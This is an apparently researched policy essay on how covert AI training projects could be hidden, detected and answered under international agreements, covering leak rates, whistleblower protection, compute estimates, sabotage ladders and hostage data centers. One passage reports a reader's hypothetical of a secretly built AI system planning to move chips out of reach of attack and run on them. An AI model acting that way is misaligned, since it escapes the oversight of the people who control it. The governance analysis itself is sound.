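The result for a small project depends almost entirely on which p is right, and the evidence for any of them is weak. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only exposed secrets, so his sample leaves out every group that kept its secret. That makes p too high. Grimes also counted everyone in an institution instead of only the people who knew, which makes p too low. He says he chose large numbers deliberately, to get a lower bound. Nobody knows which of the two errors is larger.

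Hagen adds that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee doctors published their results in medical journals, so the study was hardly secret, while Snowden took enormous personal risks. A leak also does not always expose a program, because people may not believe it, as with the émigré reports about Sverdlovsk.

Someone defected from Biopreparat after about fifteen years, which is consistent with the formula, but one case cannot confirm a probability of 82 percent. Grimes's method, applied to Biopreparat's 30,000 people over fifteen years, gives a p of 1.6 in a million, which would make Soviet staff more than twice as discreet as the American ones. If only 3,000 of them understood what the work was for, p is 16 in a million. For a project of 500 people over ten years, those two values give chances of exposure of 0.8 and 8 percent, though I would not put much weight on either.

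The formula also leaves out foreign spies, since it covers only exposure from within. If a rival's intelligence service has a 10 percent chance each year of penetrating the project, spying alone gives a 65 percent chance of discovery over ten years, compared with 2 percent from leaks at the lowest p. The Manhattan Project hid its purpose from the American public until August 1945, but Soviet intelligence had several sources inside it. Western agencies had no comparable success against Biopreparat, so spying is no more dependable a way to discover a secret project than the consciences of its staff.

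### How many people an AI project needs

A covert AI project could be much smaller than Biopreparat. The Chinese company DeepSeek credited about 200 people in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024 that rivaled leading American ones. A covert project would also need people to build a secret data center and hide the purchases for it. The staff of 500 used below is an invented example.

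| Role | People | What they would know |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 200 | What they are training |
| Data center technicians | 120 | That the building is full of AI chips |
| Security staff | 100 | That the site is secret |
| Buyers and front companies | 40 | That someone wants chips without a record |
| Officials | 40 | Nearly everything |

Construction would take hundreds more workers, who could believe that they were building an ordinary data center or warehouse.

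The agreement's wording affects how many of these people could expose the project. If only forbidden training is a breach, the useful witnesses are mainly the 240 researchers and officials. If failing to declare a cluster is also a breach, a technician who has seen the chips could also expose the project, if he or she can check whether the site is on the declared list. Publishing the list would make that easy, but it would also reveal where a country's data centers are.

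Some research needs even fewer people and very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers could have produced about half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. That much hardware fits in one server, which satellite imagery would not reveal. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wanted to reach the frontier would eventually need a bigger cluster.

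### Channels for whistleblowers

Scher, a researcher at MIRI, lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on AI research, eight of them aimed at covert projects. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective methods against hidden projects, and both could start without new technology.

A good reporting channel would let people stay anonymous and would reward them. Scher takes the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government caught with a hidden cluster might never pay a fine, so the parties to an AI agreement would have to set aside reward money in advance. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, which matters more in a country that might punish the relatives of someone who escapes.

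Informants also have to be believed. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a blog post about whether a company could hide a sudden acceleration in AI, predicts that the public would dismiss many employees' warnings as hype.

A reader of *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* replied that an informant would need proof, such as records of what the system had done or internal correspondence. An informant would need less proof under an agreement that requires parties to declare their facilities. A technician could supply an address, and inspectors with the right to enter could check whether the building held AI chips.

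That inspection might expose the technician. Richter and Kusner (2026) point out in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* that an organization can often use the timing of an audit to work out who reported it, even if the auditor never reveals a name. If six people knew about a basement server room and inspectors arrive a week after one of them returns from abroad, the security service will have an obvious reason to suspect that person.

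They propose choosing which sites to visit partly at random, so that a visit doesn't prove that anybody talked. They measure the protection with a number, δ (delta), which is the most that adding one report may change the probability of any pattern of visits. If δ is 0.1, a security service that starts with a 50 percent chance of guessing correctly whether a particular person reported can raise that chance to at most 55 percent. If the person files three reports, the limit rises to 65 percent.

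Picking a random site some of the time works badly. With ten sites, a purely random choice misses the most-reported one 90 percent of the time, and Richter and Kusner prove that the partly random method still misses it at least 80 percent of the time at a δ of 0.1. They do better by adding random noise to each site's running count of reports and visiting the site with the highest total. In their simulations, this works much better once one site has clearly more reports than the others.

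A covert project may produce only one report, and if the guarantee lets one report change the probability of a visit by no more than 10 percentage points, that report usually won't lead to a visit. The method also assumes a known list of sites, but an undeclared cluster is on no list until someone reports it. Inspectors could protect a lone informant better by getting the informant and their family out of the country before visiting, or by waiting until satellite pictures or power records gave them another reason to visit. However, the project would continue while they waited.

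Leaders could make it easier for insiders to object by publicly declaring that work on a covert project is a serious offense, even under a superior's orders, as Scher proposes. The precedent is a 1973 directive in which James Schlesinger, then head of the CIA, told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. An honest government would lose little by making such a declaration. A cheating government could make it too, just as the Soviet Union signed the convention, but it would then have to explain to its staff why the rule did not apply to them.

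### Interviews and missing researchers

Inspectors could interview insiders rather than wait for them to volunteer information. Scher proposes interviewing AI researchers, as well as officials who would probably know about a covert project, and notes that chemical weapons inspectors already have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. An official from the researcher's own country might sit in to prevent abuse, but this would also discourage the researcher from confessing, so inspectors would want to hold at least some interviews in private, preferably abroad.

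On present evidence, lie detectors would add little. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests of their personnel, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Suppose inspectors test 5,000 researchers, of whom 200 work on a covert project, and the test flags 80 percent of those on the project and 10 percent of the rest. It would flag 160 people from the project and 480 others. Scher considers even weak signals like these useful for deciding whom to investigate further, which seems right as long as nobody treats them as proof.

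Employment records may be more informative, because few people can advance frontier AI. Scher puts their number at perhaps tens of thousands worldwide, though estimates range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is included. Intelligence agencies could watch for well-known researchers who stop publishing, leave their jobs without taking another, or move to the same remote town. They could also look for salaries paid by companies with no visible business. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that this pointed to secret work on a bomb.

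An agreement that banned frontier research would make such absences harder to interpret. Scher guesses that effort in the field would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, mainly because the work would become illegal. Thousands of researchers would then change jobs and stop publishing at about the same time, and 200 recruits to a covert project could go unnoticed among them. Inspectors would need a list of the leading researchers from before the ban and a way to learn what each did afterward. Under a looser agreement that let most research continue, fewer researchers would stop publishing for innocent reasons.

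Some experts might work secretly for the covert project while employed at a declared company. Scher suggests resident auditors at companies with the relevant skills, monitoring software on work devices and, if that is not enough, secure offices without personal phones. These measures make moonlighting harder but do little to stop a government from ordering people to leave the company. A repressive state could also use the same tools to watch its scientists and catch those who want to reveal the project.

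### Whether AI workers would replace the witnesses

The strongest reason to doubt that insiders will reveal future projects is that there may be fewer insiders. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a hypothetical North Korean weapons laboratory whose staff are forbidden to leave for years, are repeatedly interrogated and know that someone reads everything they write. Such treatment is expensive and makes people less productive. AI systems already work under similar conditions at little expense. They cannot leave, and their operators can record everything they read and write and easily erase their memories. A handful of senior scientists might direct thousands of them, while other AI systems monitored the remaining staff for signs of disloyalty.

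The post is explicitly speculative, includes a warning that it may not meet readers' standards for rigor, and describes a secret acceleration as "somewhat unlikely". It is about companies, which have to attract investors and customers. A government can pay for a project without either, so the post's argument is stronger for states in that respect.

AI systems had not replaced human researchers by mid-2026. Scher writes that the leading companies are trying to automate their engineers' and researchers' work but that humans remain important to it. Citing OpenAI's leaders among others, he expects AI systems to do substantially more of this work within several years, and he thinks they may do much or even all of the research by the time an agreement takes effect. He argues that a covert project would then need computing power but no longer human experts. It would also need a copy of a capable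 enough model, and Scher doubts that companies' security could stop a well-resourced state from stealing one.

In the invented example, if AI systems did the work of 180 of the 200 researchers, the project would still need 320 of its 500 people, because someone would have to buy the chips, repair the servers and guard the doors. Over three years, at the highest p, the chance of exposure would fall from 29 to 20 percent. If AI could do this work only in the third year, the chance would be 26 percent. A state that took over an existing data center and ran it with 50 trusted people would reduce the chance much further, to 4 percent.

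The people who remained would also be the best informed. Biopreparat's second-in-command and the director of one of its institutes revealed its secret, and both would still have had their jobs if it had dismissed all its junior scientists. A senior insider at an AI project could take out more evidence than they did, because the records managers used to monitor their AI workers would also document what those workers had done.

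## What a hidden project could achieve, and what its discovery would change

Defectors, satellites and chip counts all take time to expose a hidden project, so its speed matters as much as its secrecy. Other parties get many chances to find a project that needs ten years to build something dangerous, but almost none if it needs only three months.

### What half a million chips can do

The covert project in one branch of Plan A's story has only 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents, but at 40 percent efficiency those chips would perform, in a year,

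500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.2 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is about twelve times the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Companies have probably run larger ones since. If the largest run kept growing four- to fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured up to 2024, it would reach 3 to 5 × 10²⁷ by the end of 2026. The hidden cluster could match that in six to nine months.

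Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that an open American national project could have about 27 million H100-equivalents, 54 times as many as a covert project with about 500,000. The covert project could therefore repeat what the leading companies did recently, but it could not keep up with a rival that was free to race.

Where an agreement bans training above a fixed limit, a much smaller cluster is enough to break it. Ten thousand chips can exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, in about three days. Gaining an advantage takes more than a single run over the limit, because developers try out ideas in many smaller runs before the one that produces the finished system. A team that wants to go beyond published methods needs a lot of its chips for those trials.

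### Why Plan A expects more than a decade

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a pause takes full effect in 2030, when companies would otherwise have reached superintelligence in about 2031. In the covert branch of the scenario, a hidden project seems to need until about 2044. A reader who commented on the scenario found this timing baffling and asked why one year's work should take more than ten years.

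A member of the team answered that computing power is a key driver of progress and that the hidden project has very little of it. About half of the 200 million chips go to AI research and development, so the project's 500,000 chips compare with roughly 100 million. In another exchange, under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the team said the project has about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had just before the deal. With 500,000 hidden chips, that implies a laboratory with 15 million.

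The team's full model has many parts, but two of its numbers roughly reproduce the result. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing makes an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, go about five times faster. Since 10 to the power 0.7 is 5, a hidden project would need

T = W × r^0.7

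years, where W is the number of years the leading laboratory would have needed and r is how many times fewer chips the hidden project has. With W at 1 and r at 30, T is about 11 years. This stretches the team's rule somewhat, because it describes what happens when chips are added and the formula applies it to a project with fewer.

The formula makes it possible to change one assumption at a time.

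| Assumption changed | Years needed |
|---|---|
| None (30 times fewer chips, one year's work left, no outside help) | 11 |
| Ten times fewer chips | 5 |
| A hundred times fewer chips | 25 |
| Ten times the chips only triples research speed | 5 |
| Research speed rises in step with chips | 30 |
| Leaked methods supply half of the remaining work | 5.4 |
| Leaked methods supply three quarters of it | 2.7 |
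| The project starts seven months further behind | 17 |
| The project starts only three months from the goal | 2.7 |

No single change in the table brings the project under two years, but the effects of the changes multiply. With a tenth as many chips and half the work leaked, it would need two and a half years. The estimate of more than a decade therefore holds only if the state is unlucky, or the other parties are careful, in several respects at once.

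Timing affects the last two rows most. A member of the Plan A team has said that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal begins after AI systems have automated coding, because less work remains. In the scenario, the deal begins a year before that.

The team's best guess is that a covert project has around a 10 percent chance of reaching its target undetected before 2040. The target is AI that outperforms the best human experts at practically all mental work, the level just below superintelligence. The team assumes that the project could not secretly use the expert-level systems that companies offer legally, because monitors would notice anyone using them for AI research.

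Chip failures might end a slow project before inspectors found it. One commenter believed that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If 500,000 chips failed steadily over five years, they would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in total, as much as all of them would perform in two and a half years without failures, and an eleven-year project would never finish. The state could run the chips more gently or divert new ones, but chip accounting could expose the project each time the state diverted more.

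### Ahead of whom?

The same hidden cluster is more dangerous under some agreements than others. In Plan A, other countries legally run huge numbers of expert-level AI systems, which could help them defend themselves, and the world's stock of chips keeps growing. A hidden project would have to overtake all of this. Under a halt like MIRI's, it would only have to keep developing AI after everyone else had stopped.

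The AI Futures Project accepts this point. When a reader of its scenario proposed dismantling the chip industry altogether, a team member replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little advantage in Plan A but might matter a great deal after a shutdown. By 2040 the hidden project could have made its methods 10 to 100 times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research.

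The reader was less worried because a hidden superintelligence in a world without advanced chips and robots would have to build factories before it could build armies, and other governments would notice. In Plan A, by contrast, it could try to take over machines that already exist. The argument about factories is weaker for cyberattacks, which don't need them. The reader separately guessed that spies would have a more than 70 percent chance of uncovering such a project.

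### What leaks to a hidden project

The most direct public evidence on leakage is the gap between the best private models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that by some assessments open Chinese models in 2026 trail the leading American ones by three to six months. Epoch AI's broader estimates put the gap at about seven months. A covert project could download an open model for free, so in 2026 no state would have to start more than about seven months behind. If an agreement froze the private models, the gap would probably close within a year.

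The gap shows that commercial secrecy holds rivals back for months, not years. It only partly reflects how fast secrets escape, because the Chinese companies that narrowed it also made their own discoveries and had far more chips than many hidden projects would.

The Cipher Brief argues, in another context, that a lead of a few months in AI means little because armed forces take years to turn the technology into an advantage in battle. A covert military project would face the same delay, which would give the other side more time. Hacking is again the exception. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US commission on China that the leading models have begun to provide a tactical advantage, above all in cybersecurity.

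Lohn focused mainly on theft. He said China used to have little reason to steal American AI, but that this is changing. Anthropic did not release its Mythos model for outsiders to test, so a government that wants to know what it can do has to steal it. The companies also hold thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which would be valuable on their own.

Stealing a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, would close the gap immediately. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that these files can run to terabytes but are trivial to copy for anyone with unrestricted access. At a gigabit per second, two terabytes take about four and a half hours. Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, would make each data center's outside connection so slow that copying the weights would take decades. At 25 kilobits per second, the same transfer would take about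 twenty years, but the data center could send out little besides text.

Methods are harder to contain than weights because people can carry ideas out in their heads. Plan A does not try to contain methods. It requires companies to publish their research, partly so that nobody has much incentive to invest in new algorithms. Hidden projects can read that research too, but the team accepts this because it wants legal progress to come mainly from additional chips, which a hidden project cannot copy. One team member has conceded that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators rather than publication.

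How much this matters depends on how quickly better methods reduce the computing needed. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI's draft cites, a training run that occupies the 500,000 chips for a year would take four months after one year of progress, six weeks after two years, and two weeks after three.

A hidden cluster may not benefit that much from published research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examined innovations from 2012 to 2023, a period for which earlier research had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Its experiments on small models and survey of other studies accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the remainder came from methods that help more in larger training runs. A project with 1,000 chips would therefore gain less from reading the leaders' papers than the average figure suggests, and much less than a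 project with 500,000.

Forethought suggests that governments could favor methods that work only at very large scale, and could have legal software and chips designed for each other so that the software runs badly on other chips.

### Declared chips as dry tinder

A state that wanted to break the agreement might not need hidden chips. It could expel the inspectors and use its declared chips. If the world has 200 million H100-equivalents and the state has a fifth of them, which is China's share in Plan A by 2040, it has 40 million, 80 times the hidden 500,000. By the formula above, work that takes eleven years on the hidden chips would take about six months on the declared ones.

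Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls such chips dry tinder. Plan A holds back algorithms from about 2030 but lets the number of chips grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. An intelligence explosion would go 25 times faster than in 2030 if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. One that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks in 2033 or a day in 2040. Algorithms that are published but forbidden add to the danger, because a state could start using all of them at once.

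How bad this is depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson concedes that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster changes little. If a chip shortage would have prevented one, Plan A could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that the deal will dissolve or seriously degrade by 2040 at about 50 percent, five times its estimate for a successful covert project, which suggests that collapse deserves at least as much attention as concealment. The two dangers can also combine. In the discussion of Plan A, a reader imagined a secretly built system planning how to move a few percent of the declared chips out of reach of attack and then running on them.

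Davidson leans toward the reverse approach, at least at first. Governments would stop making more chips and let methods improve slowly under supervision. If that turned out badly, they could add chips later, whereas nobody would want to scrap existing factories and data centers.

This makes the agreement safer against collapse, but he acknowledges that it also makes hidden clusters more dangerous, because better methods can leak to a hidden project in a way that chips can't. It also keeps a hidden cluster large relative to the world's chip stock. Five hundred thousand chips would remain one in 400 if the stock were frozen, but would fall to one in 40,000 if it grew a hundredfold. The choice therefore depends on whether the parties consider collapse or cheating more likely.

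### After detection, what?

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published *After Detection—What?* in Foreign Affairs. Governments negotiating arms control were arguing mostly about how to detect violations, and Iklé thought they were neglecting the harder problem of how to respond to them. Detection alone does not deter violations, because a government considering one also weighs what it would gain and what others would do afterward. If it expects no effective response, the prospect of being caught won't deter it.

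Events in the 1930s support his view. Britain and France knew that Germany was rearming in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, and did little to stop it while Germany was still weak. North Korea likewise built a bomb after inspectors had exposed its false declaration.

Even after discovering a hidden AI project, the other parties might also be unable to eliminate what it had produced. Israel was able to end Syria's plutonium program by bombing the unfinished reactor, but a finished AI training run produces a file that fits on one hard drive. Bombing the cluster would make the model harder to improve or to run in many copies, but would not destroy it. The other parties would also struggle to prove that no copy had left the building.

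### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any great power able to sabotage a rival's project would do so, without waiting for a treaty, before the rival gained a monopoly on superintelligence or lost control of it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

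The proposal includes a ladder of increasingly severe actions. It starts with spies reading a laboratory's messages. The next step is hidden attacks that corrupt data or make chips fail more often, which the victims may mistake for ordinary bugs because training is unpredictable. Open cyberattacks on the data center or its power plant follow, then missiles, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the missiles to be unnecessary. They want each side to know the ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war, and they would use the threat to obtain inspections.

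They also argue that defending against such attacks is impractical. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as the usual 18 to 30 months, or between four and a half and twelve and a half years, and a rival could interfere with construction during that time. Such a project on the scale of the world's largest supercomputer could cost several hundred billion dollars.

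These costs protect the other parties much less against the projects discussed here. A covert cluster of 10,000 chips is far from the largest in the world, and its best protection is its secret location, because saboteurs need to know where to strike. Malicious software planted in common data center equipment might reach a hidden site by chance, but the attackers could not count on that.

RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected to the proposal in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which threatens a response to an attack that everyone would notice, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first because of something its rival might soon be able to do. Governments may not be able to tell how close a rival's project is to that capability, and could strike too early or too late. The analysts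 also question whether sabotage would stop a determined state that can disperse and rebuild its computing, and warn that strikes on a nuclear power's territory could start a war.

Although the risk of war would remain, a treaty that required members to declare their clusters would answer some of these objections, because nobody would have to judge how close a hidden cluster is to superintelligence before acting.

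### Hostage data centers

Plan A applies a version of this threat to declared chips. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the other government kept sending encrypted messages authorizing them to run. If either side broke the deal, the other could switch off the violator's chips and destroy its data centers. The AI Futures Project calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. Hendrycks complained that the idea drew on MAIM without credit, and the team agreed to add a citation.

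Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat to destroy a violator's data centers. In the nuclear standoff, fear of retaliation keeps both sides from attacking. Here, the same fear would keep China from destroying American data centers, because it would expect to lose its own, so nothing would deter an American violation. A strike would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could replace the chips, which by the 2030s might mean destroying most of the physical economy.

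The side that carried out the threat might also end up weaker. Plan A lets each country keep some chips in storage in proportion to what it had before the deal. Destroying everything else would cut China's computing power from about half of America's to about a tenth.

A government might also respond too slowly. If an intelligence explosion takes days, a government that deliberates for a few days would act too late to stop it. The violator might have disabled the shutdown mechanism, or be ready to fly in troops to defend the data centers. If a third power such as Europe were involved, no location would put the data centers within reach of every rival. One reader told Forethought that good enough verification would solve most of these problems. Verification would help with slow detection, but not with a president who knows about the violation and decides not to act.

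Davidson suggests programming reliable AI systems to bomb data centers when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, like the one Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, would rule that out.

### Comparing the answers

The timings in this table are rough judgments for a hidden cluster in a major power.

| Answer | Time to take effect | Effect on the hidden project | Cost to the country that answers |
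|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the agreement | Days | None directly | It loses its view of declared sites |
| Match the violation | Months | The project loses its lead | Both sides now do the dangerous work |
| Sanctions | Months to years | Repairs and expansion become harder | Lost trade and counter-sanctions |
| Sabotage | Hours if prepared, otherwise months | Delay, perhaps without an obvious culprit | It uses up secret access and may invite revenge |
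| Force | Days | The cluster is gone, but copies of the model may survive | Risk of war |

Suspending the treaty is the easiest response to justify, because international law allows a party to do so after another's serious breach. But suspension alone doesn't punish the violator, which keeps its hidden cluster and gains the use of its declared chips. It is useful mainly because it permits other responses.

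If the hidden project is slow, the other side can catch up quickly by matching the violation. Suppose it discovers the project after two years and puts 30 times as many chips on the same work. By the formula above, it moves about eleven times as fast and catches up in about eleven weeks. If it first needs six months to reassemble its researchers and restart, it catches up about nine months after the discovery. A government that expects this has little to gain from cheating. But if both states end up racing toward the system the agreement was meant to prevent, the agreement has failed at its main purpose.

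Sanctions would work best against a long project. A cluster that is already running needs few imports at first, but over a decade it needs replacement chips, and a state without its own chip factories would struggle to get them. Sanctions would be weaker against the United States or China, because both make chips and can retaliate. In their 2026 disputes over chips and minerals, each has responded quickly to the other's restrictions.

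The encrypted messages in Plan A would allow a milder penalty than destruction. Instead of shutting down every declared chip, the injured party could withhold permission to run from, say, 10 percent of them until inspectors had entered the suspected site. This could take effect within hours, would cost the violator money every day and would be easy to reverse. It would not affect the hidden cluster, so it could only persuade a government to admit inspectors if that government valued its legal computing more than keeping the cluster secret.

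### When the answer comes too late

Suppose a hidden project faces a 25 percent chance of discovery each year and needs T years to finish, while the other parties need R years to stop it once they know. They succeed only if they discover it at least R years before the end, and the chance of that is

1 − 0.75^(T − R)

when T is greater than R, and zero otherwise.

| Time the project needs | Response takes 1 month | 1 year | 3 years |
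|---|---|---|---|
| 11 years | 96% | 94% | 90% |
| 2.7 years | 53% | 39% | 0% |
| 90 days | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Even a slow response strongly deters the eleven-year project. A three-year response does not deter a project that needs 2.7 years, as in two rows of the earlier table, however good the inspectors are, because the project would finish first. The only useful measures against a ninety-day run are those taken before it starts, such as finding the building while it is under construction.

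Nuclear diplomacy has usually been slow by this standard. More than two years passed between the inspectors' discovery in North Korea and the deal that froze its program. The IAEA's board took fifteen months to report Iran to the Security Council after finding it in breach.

Governments could save time by agreeing in advance on how to respond to each kind of violation. With Iran, they decided case by case, which took a long time. Plan A leaves much of this open. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan only half a deal because it explains how governments would see what others are doing but not how they would decide how to respond. The AI Futures Project replied under the critique that research transparency and the threat to destroy chips would already be a large improvement, and that nations would have to handle everything else case by case.

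A fixed response is dangerous because the accusation that triggers it may be false, as the American claims about Iraqi weapons were in 2003. A faster penalty also leaves less time to check the accusation. That is a good reason to automate only steps that governments can undo, such as withholding the authorization that chips need to run, and to leave decisions about missile strikes to people who have seen the evidence.
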